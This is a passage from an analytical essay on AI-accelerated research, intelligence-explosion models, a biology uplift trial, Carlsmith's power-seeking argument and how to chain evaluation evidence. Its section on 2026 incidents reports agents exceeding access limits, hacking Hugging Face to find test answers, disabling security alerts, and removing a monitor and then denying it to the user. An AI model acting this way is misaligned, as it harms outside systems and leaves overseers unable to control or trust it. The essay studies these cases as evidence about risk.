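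Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by ten points, so even the best model may have had little ability to judge proposals. The test measures agreement with experts rather than how the research turned out, so a model that disagreed may sometimes have been right.

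A more encouraging result comes from Anthropic, which found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Models are evidently improving at this, but the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

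### From faster tasks to faster progress

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that people also write more code when coding becomes easier. The eightfold increase could come from a coding speed-up of at least 23 times, with much of the extra code worth little, or from a smaller speed-up with valuable extra code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

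Researchers' own impressions are not much better evidence. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Experienced programmers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

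The best measurement of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

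The acceleration is fairly well supported, but its cause is less certain. Epoch AI found that progress on a similar index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and well before AI was doing much research. A new training method could have had a similar effect this time. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (computing power) wasn't responsible, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment about the 80%. METR took no payment for the work, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

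If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to get faster by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is that labour has to be about ten times as fast.

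Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly consistent. Such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement adds only a little support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up labour about five times would be enough to double the pace of progress. On either estimate, a company's claim that its researchers work ten times faster doesn't mean that AI is improving ten times faster.

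### When a speed-up feeds on itself

A single doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain from handing work to agents. For an explosion, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. Economists usually analyse this with a model in which *S* is the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

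The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling *S* also doubles research effort. *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the formula becomes:

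growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, growth accelerates, and when it is smaller, growth slows down. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With λ − β = −0.2, it multiplies the growth rate by about 0.87. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
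| 0.2 | 10 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 14 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. No real technology can do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

Past progress gives a way to estimate whether λ is larger than β. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, then equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. An *r* above 1 means acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic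 scale that is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or an *r* of 1.07. The paper also collects other researchers' estimates:

| What researchers studied | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of AI software (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

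Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data are consistent with progress either accelerating or fading. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that, after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if *r* stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

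Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For an explosion, Tadepalli's own model requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough and the efficiency of running it to improve fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations covering the uncertainty in the data, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

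The requirement about taking over tasks may be harder to meet than these results suggest. Tadepalli calculates from METR's time horizons that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. This calculation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But on the Remote Labor Index, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, and models still do badly at choosing between two proposals, which is a short task.

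### Scarce computers and slow experiments

Millions of AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves that compute out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on how easily extra labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

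| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

If σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort (*R*), so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If σ is 1, research effort rises only with the square root of labour, so progress accelerates only if λ is more than twice β.

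Published estimates of σ range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues think much depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion, but it might if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, but the agents' method for supervising stronger models worked in small experiments and then didn't transfer cleanly.

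An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to that work fell by 59% in a week. Other projects expanded enough to offset about 85% of the drop, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for computing power.

Training time also limits how fast AI can progress, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If each generation doubles *S* and takes at least three months, *S* can grow at most 16-fold a year. That would still be far faster than recent progress, and developers might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model instead of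 training a new one from scratch.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the best-known philosophical criticism of the intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supported their assumptions about growth. Ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks can hold back a process even when most of it speeds up.

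Chalmers gave a reason to expect large returns to intelligence. He suggested that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an ordinary person is small on a larger scale, but that it made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. This shows at most that a small advantage can have a large effect once. An intelligence explosion needs the advantage to keep producing large effects as the easy inventions run out. Thorstad makes a similar point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought AI might become easier to improve as it approached human level. Thorstad accepts that a breakthrough could make progress easier for a while but sees no reason to expect this to last.

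One reply is that diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. In the economists' model, improvements always get harder to find, but growth still speeds up if λ is larger than β. Thorstad can accept this, because he doesn't claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. He asks for evidence that growth would be strong enough to overcome them. The estimates of *r* are that kind of evidence, but so far they are too uncertain to establish an explosion or to justify dismissing one.

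Another reply is to defend a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI enough to affect safety within a short time. In the model, with λ − β = 0.2, *S* has to rise 100,000-fold before progress is ten times as fast, but only 32-fold before it is twice as fast. At the recent rate of efficiency gains, a 32-fold rise would take less than four years even without acceleration. Nobody knows whether software has room for a 100,000-fold improvement, so Thorstad's doubts damage the extreme claim much more than the weaker one. Even a doubling of the pace of progress would leave governments and safety researchers less time to prepare.

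### What the next few years could show

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

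The pace of progress at Anthropic should help show who is closer. If the feedback is strong, the pace should keep rising, perhaps to three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in compute. If the pace stays near double the old rate or falls back, a one-off gain is the better explanation. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, so we should know by late 2027 whether it was right to extrapolate.

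Better data on efficiency would be even more informative. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the runs with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth of the range and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could report how much compute their best models need to reach a fixed score each year. Chan and colleagues also want them to report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help researchers estimate the effect of compute. A company could learn more by giving some teams extra computers and others extra agents, then comparing their results.

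Evidence that AI can choose research directions would support predictions of an explosion, especially if its choices led to better models than experienced researchers' choices did. Sceptics would gain support if AI came to lead most research work without speeding up progress much. If Claude's share of that work rose from 26% to 80% and Anthropic's models improved no faster than they do now, the work people still do, or the computers they share with the agents, would probably be limiting progress.

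## From capability to claims of catastrophic harm

Faster AI progress would bring dangerous abilities sooner, and some researchers fear that these could lead to catastrophe. They usually worry about either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon. In loss of control, the system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. A claim about either danger needs four kinds of evidence.

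| Evidence | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system gives real help with an attack | The system can gain access, money or computers that nobody gave it |
| Intent or propensity | Someone wants to carry out the attack and would use AI for it | The system would do this when free to act |
| Opportunity | The attacker can get the model, materials and equipment | The system has a route to networks or accounts it could exploit |
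| Failed safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and the police don't stop the attack | Isolation, monitoring and shutdown don't stop the system |

Strong evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill, but its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody.

Neither danger requires AGI, since a model that was good only at virology or hacking could give an attacker the skill they lack. Calling a system AGI also doesn't show that it poses either danger, because the label is at most evidence of capability. That evidence can be weak because most educated adults couldn't make a virus. A system that only matched them might be little help to someone who wanted to make one.

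### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants any methods. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

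Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

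Some of the data suggest that AI gave modest help. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and spot a bad answer, while beginners often can't. The models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A prediction of the trial's outcome based on the written tests would probably have been far too high. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected a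 large effect, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed.

The trial ended in August 2025, and its newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst case, since a skilled user or a model connected to laboratory tools might do much better. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in that the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials.

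It also measured only one of the things that determine how many attacks succeed:

successful attacks = attempts × chance of success × chance that nobody stops them

If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and also led twice as many people to try, there would be 2.8 times as many successful attacks. Finding out whether more people would try takes different evidence, such as police records and users' attempts to get forbidden help from chatbots.

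### Danger thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and they act without waiting for a statistically significant effect. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help.

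A trial can find no significant effect from a model without ruling out a dangerous effect, so a company may still be right to treat the model as dangerous. But a model can reach a danger threshold without anyone having shown that it can help a beginner make a weapon.

These judgments are getting harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Companies also largely judge their own models. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that experts think the models behind July's attack on Hugging Face may have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI did not rate any model "critical" for cybersecurity until Astra, two months after the attack.

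In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article. The new arrangement may work as well as the old one, but the company still decides whether its own product is too dangerous, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators.

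### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed argument that loss of control could end in catastrophe is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He says they need not outperform people in every important domain.

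The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
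| 4. Some systems in use seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

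If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep his other numbers, the probability rises only to just under 10%. So even proof that such systems exist and that companies want to use them would leave most of the argument still to establish. Observations could change the probability of each premise:

| Premise | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | Agents carry out months of open-ended work and plan around obstacles | Progress on such work stalls for years |
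| 2. Incentives | Customers pay more for agents that act on their own | Sets of narrow tools do the same work as cheaply |
| 3. Hard to make safe | Training removes misbehaviour in tests, but it returns in real use | Good behaviour carries over to situations that developers never trained for |
| 4. Great damage | Losses caused by agents grow despite repeated fixes | Incidents become rarer as more people use stronger agents |
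| 5. Permanent loss of power | Operators repeatedly fail to shut agents down | Defenders quickly contain even capable agents |
| 6. Catastrophe | Powerful systems show no concern for human interests | Such systems reliably protect what people value |

The evidence for the first two premises is much stronger than it was in 2021. Agents now find previously unknown security flaws and work for hours without help, and companies compete to sell these agents. The sixth premise depends mainly on values, so observations can only slightly change how plausible it is. Most of the disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth premises.

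### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power mainly because power helps with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a much stronger claim. Money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

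Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity. Defenders of the argument need a reason to expect goals so badly wrong that a system would accept the end of human control to achieve them. Their usual examples involve very simple programs. In one, developers rewarded a program for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

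Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions far better than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan. It's weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently.

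Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, meant to show that keeping options open is useful under most possible goals. Being shut down removes nearly all of an agent's options, so the theorem seems to imply that agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad denies that it establishes the catastrophic claim. It shows at most what would be useful to an agent, and someone can decline to do what would be useful, as in his bank example.

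Other critics think Carlsmith was too optimistic. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that a 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith suspected that his estimate might instead be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### The incidents of 2026

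Since July, OpenAI has published cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had listed 19 by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and the company had missed many of them for months. In one case, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable, but they went ahead.

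The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked for the answers to their hacking test on other companies' computers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm outside systems and paused, but it continued when another agent wrote "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

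All four kinds of evidence are present for a break-in at one company. The agents had the skill, used it without being asked, and found a route to the internet, and the safeguards failed. Some agents recognised that an action was probably wrong and did it anyway, which makes Thorstad's point about moral understanding less reassuring.

Incidents continued after OpenAI tightened its controls. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent switched off automatic security alerts because an earlier instruction had told it not to send messages. Another removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

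These incidents have two main interpretations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. On this view, better test conditions would remove most of the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, sees an early form of instrumental convergence in the way OpenAI's models get around restrictions to finish a task. The two accounts are compatible. An impossible task may explain why an agent started looking for unusual routes, and instrumental convergence may explain why it sought access and passwords.

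None of the published cases involves an agent seeking power as a lasting goal or trying to take over a country. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get test answers, and some kept attacking for days after they had a correct one because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. We also can't tell from these cases how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI hasn't published how many comparable runs went well. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's instructions and software. So the incidents make Carlsmith's third premise more plausible and are some evidence for the fourth, but they provide very little evidence about the fifth.

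### Judging a danger before it happens

There might be no direct proof that AI can cause a catastrophe until one happens. Engineers in other fields deal with this problem by studying near misses. When two planes come too close, for example, an airline can find out which precautions failed and which one prevented the collision.

In July, isolation failed, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the test. Staff had noticed warning signs in late May, but those responsible for responding didn't understand their significance. The damage was limited partly because the agents were after something unimportant, which shouldn't be counted as a safeguard. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company made this judgment in hindsight, and one of its agents removed a monitor in October.

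Near misses are useful only if people report them in enough detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should include and what records companies should keep for investigators. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found many public reports too brief to grade with confidence. Reporting rules may also fail to cover near misses. For example, OpenAI's agents once took over a German wiki to exchange tips on cheating. The EU's code of practice has categories for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident doesn't fit neatly into either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

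The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for the claim, which people sometimes make, that AI must be fairly safe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release. The probability of four years without one would still have been 0.9⁴, or 66%. Someone who began by thinking that a 10% yearly risk and no risk at all were equally likely should now give the 10% risk a probability of 40%. If the choice were between a 1% yearly risk and none, the probability of the 1% risk would fall only from 50% to 49%. Earlier models were also much weaker, so their record is a poor guide to the next ones.

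The absence of smaller harms gives sceptics a stronger case. Carlsmith expects failures of growing severity before any disaster. If capable agents spread through the economy for several years and the damage they do keeps shrinking, that should count heavily against his fourth premise. He also expects each serious failure to lead to new laws and better practices, much as nuclear accidents made some countries cautious about nuclear power. OpenAI did pause some of its training after July. Some people reply that a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win. This is possible, but good behaviour isn't evidence of danger, so they need other evidence, such as signs of hidden goals inside the model.

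Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. A simple calculation helps with some decisions. A precaution is worth its cost if:

cost < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

A $1 billion measure against the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that damage by at least 0.1 percentage points. Better isolation for hacking tests could plausibly meet that standard, and a company can undo it if it proves unnecessary. A permanent ban on advanced AI would cost far more and could prevent medical discoveries, so it needs much stronger evidence. Almost any measure looks worthwhile if someone combines an enormous harm with an invented probability, so the probability has to come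 from evidence about capability, propensity, opportunity and safeguards, even if that evidence is incomplete.

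## Joining the steps into one argument

Carlsmith designed his six premises as a single chain, but most arguments from a test score to a change in the world combine separate studies. One team tests a model, another studies how well people check its work, a third collects employment data, and a reader joins the results. Reynolds argues that the conclusion can fail even if every study is sound, because good evidence for each of two steps isn't necessarily good evidence for an inference that relies on both. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to check that the steps connect before judging the argument by its weakest step.

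### Whether two studies meet

Reynolds describes each end of an inference by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Two studies join directly only if the end point of one matches the starting point of the next in all five respects. If they differ in any of them, someone has to supply separate evidence to bridge the difference. His example is a law firm that wants to rely on a legal benchmark:

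| | Benchmark | The firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a language model | The model, a legal database and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written under the benchmark's rules | Two kinds of research request from the firm's files |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious error left in the final memo |
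| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but they differ in every row. The two outcomes aren't comparable even though both are percentages, since a ten-point gain on the benchmark needn't lower the error rate in memos by ten points.

Suppose the model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the product's drafts. Both percentages could be accurate and a fifth of the final memos could still have a serious gap, because the product might fail to find the decisive case for one request in five. Neither test would detect this, because the benchmark supplies the text and the review study counts only invented citations. To check for such gaps, the firm could have lawyers list the decisive cases for each request before the product runs, then check the memos against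 the list.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

Sellers of legal research tools left a gap of this kind in their advertising. They reasoned that because a tool drew on a trustworthy database, whatever it wrote would be true. The tools search the database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that the sellers offered no data to support such claims.

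Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 queries, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The LexisNexis tool and one from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and a second Thomson Reuters tool did so about twice as often. Even a genuine document can lead to a wrong answer. In a trial query before the main test, the LexisNexis tool applied a standard from a real Supreme Court case that the court had since overruled.

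Searching a database did help, since GPT-4 without one hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The tests date from May 2024, so the rates don't describe current products. In a different test from July 2025, legal tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 69% for human lawyers. A tool can evidently fall short of its advertising and still do better than lawyers on some questions. That could be a good reason to buy one, but users would still need to check its citations.

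### When the studies match but the result is still wrong

Two studies can match in all five respects and still give a wrong answer when someone combines them. Suppose one study relates systems' benchmark scores to defects in their drafts, and another measures how many of those defects reviewers catch. Let *B* be a system's benchmark result, *D* the state of a draft (sound or defective), and *Z* a final memo that is still defective after review. A vertical bar means "given". The probability of a defective memo from a system with a particular benchmark result is:

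P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B), summed over the possible states of *D*

P(D | B) is how often a system with that benchmark result produces a draft in each state. P(Z | D, B) is how often the final memo is defective, given the state of the draft and the benchmark result.

The review study may report only P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems. We can use this average in place of P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark result gives no further information about the final memo once we know the state of the draft. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Without it, the combined figure will be right only if the errors cancel out.

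Suppose 20% of a high-scoring system's drafts are defective, reviewers catch 90% of defects on average, and review doesn't make any sound drafts defective. We would then expect 2% of final memos to be defective (10% of 20%). But a strong system's mistakes may be harder to catch. It might leave out an important case, while a weaker system might invent a citation that anyone can look up. If reviewers catch only half of the strong system's defects, 10% of its final memos will be defective, five times the estimate.

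The 90% average could still be accurate. For example, the review study might have covered 100 drafts from the strong system, 20 of them defective, and 200 drafts from two weaker systems, 100 of them defective. If reviewers caught 10 of the strong system's defective drafts and 98 of the weaker systems', they caught 108 of 120, or 90%. That would leave 10 defective memos in 100 from the strong system and 2 in 200 from the weaker ones. A firm that chose the strong system for its higher benchmark score and better drafts would therefore end up with a higher rate of defective memos after review, 10% instead of 1%.

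Comparing descriptions of the two studies wouldn't expose this problem. Someone has to know enough about legal review to suspect that reviewers miss some kinds of mistake more often, and the study has to report catch rates for each system or each kind of mistake, because an overall average can hide these differences. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the model's overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but its scores on individual questions changed by almost seven points on average, some up and some down.

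Evaluators also have to carry uncertainty from one study to the next. Twenty drafts from one model aren't evidence about twenty models, and two studies that share questions or use closely related models may contain the same errors.

### Chains, convergence and direct evidence

Studies form a chain when each starts from the previous one's result. Benchmark scores might predict defects in drafts, for example, and those defects might predict defects in final memos. Direct evidence from the setting that matters can make a chain unnecessary. Studies converge when each bears on the same claim separately. A benchmark, an expert assessment and an experiment on a model's internal workings might all suggest that the model can reason, without using one another's results.

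LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students using an AI legal research tool produced about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, and they were much more productive. Because the trial measured hallucinations in the students' work directly, nobody had to estimate the tool's error rate and then guess how many errors the students would catch.

Reynolds uses invented results to show how a firm could judge direct evidence. The firm decides it can accept serious errors in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It then tests its product on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get.

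| Test | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the true rate | Claim that the rate is below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |

"Unresolved" means that the evidence is missing or too imprecise to decide. The firm could use the product for termination clauses, with the same review procedure. It would have to set the 3% limit and define the types of request before seeing the results, because people can make almost any failed claim pass by narrowing it afterwards.

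A good result wouldn't show that the legal benchmark predicts errors, though. The firm tested only one system, so it can't tell whether a higher score would have meant fewer errors. To find out, it would have to give the same requests to several systems with different scores.

Reynolds's full procedure is expensive, and he says researchers still need to study whether it leads to better decisions. A smaller test would be enough for a tool that only suggests search terms, since a mistake there would do little harm.

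### Multiplying probabilities

Even when the steps do form a chain, each one adds uncertainty. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. So someone who finds every step convincing should still expect at least one to be false. Carlsmith multiplied probabilities in the same way to get his 5%.

The opposite error is to make a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into many stages. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplied them. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

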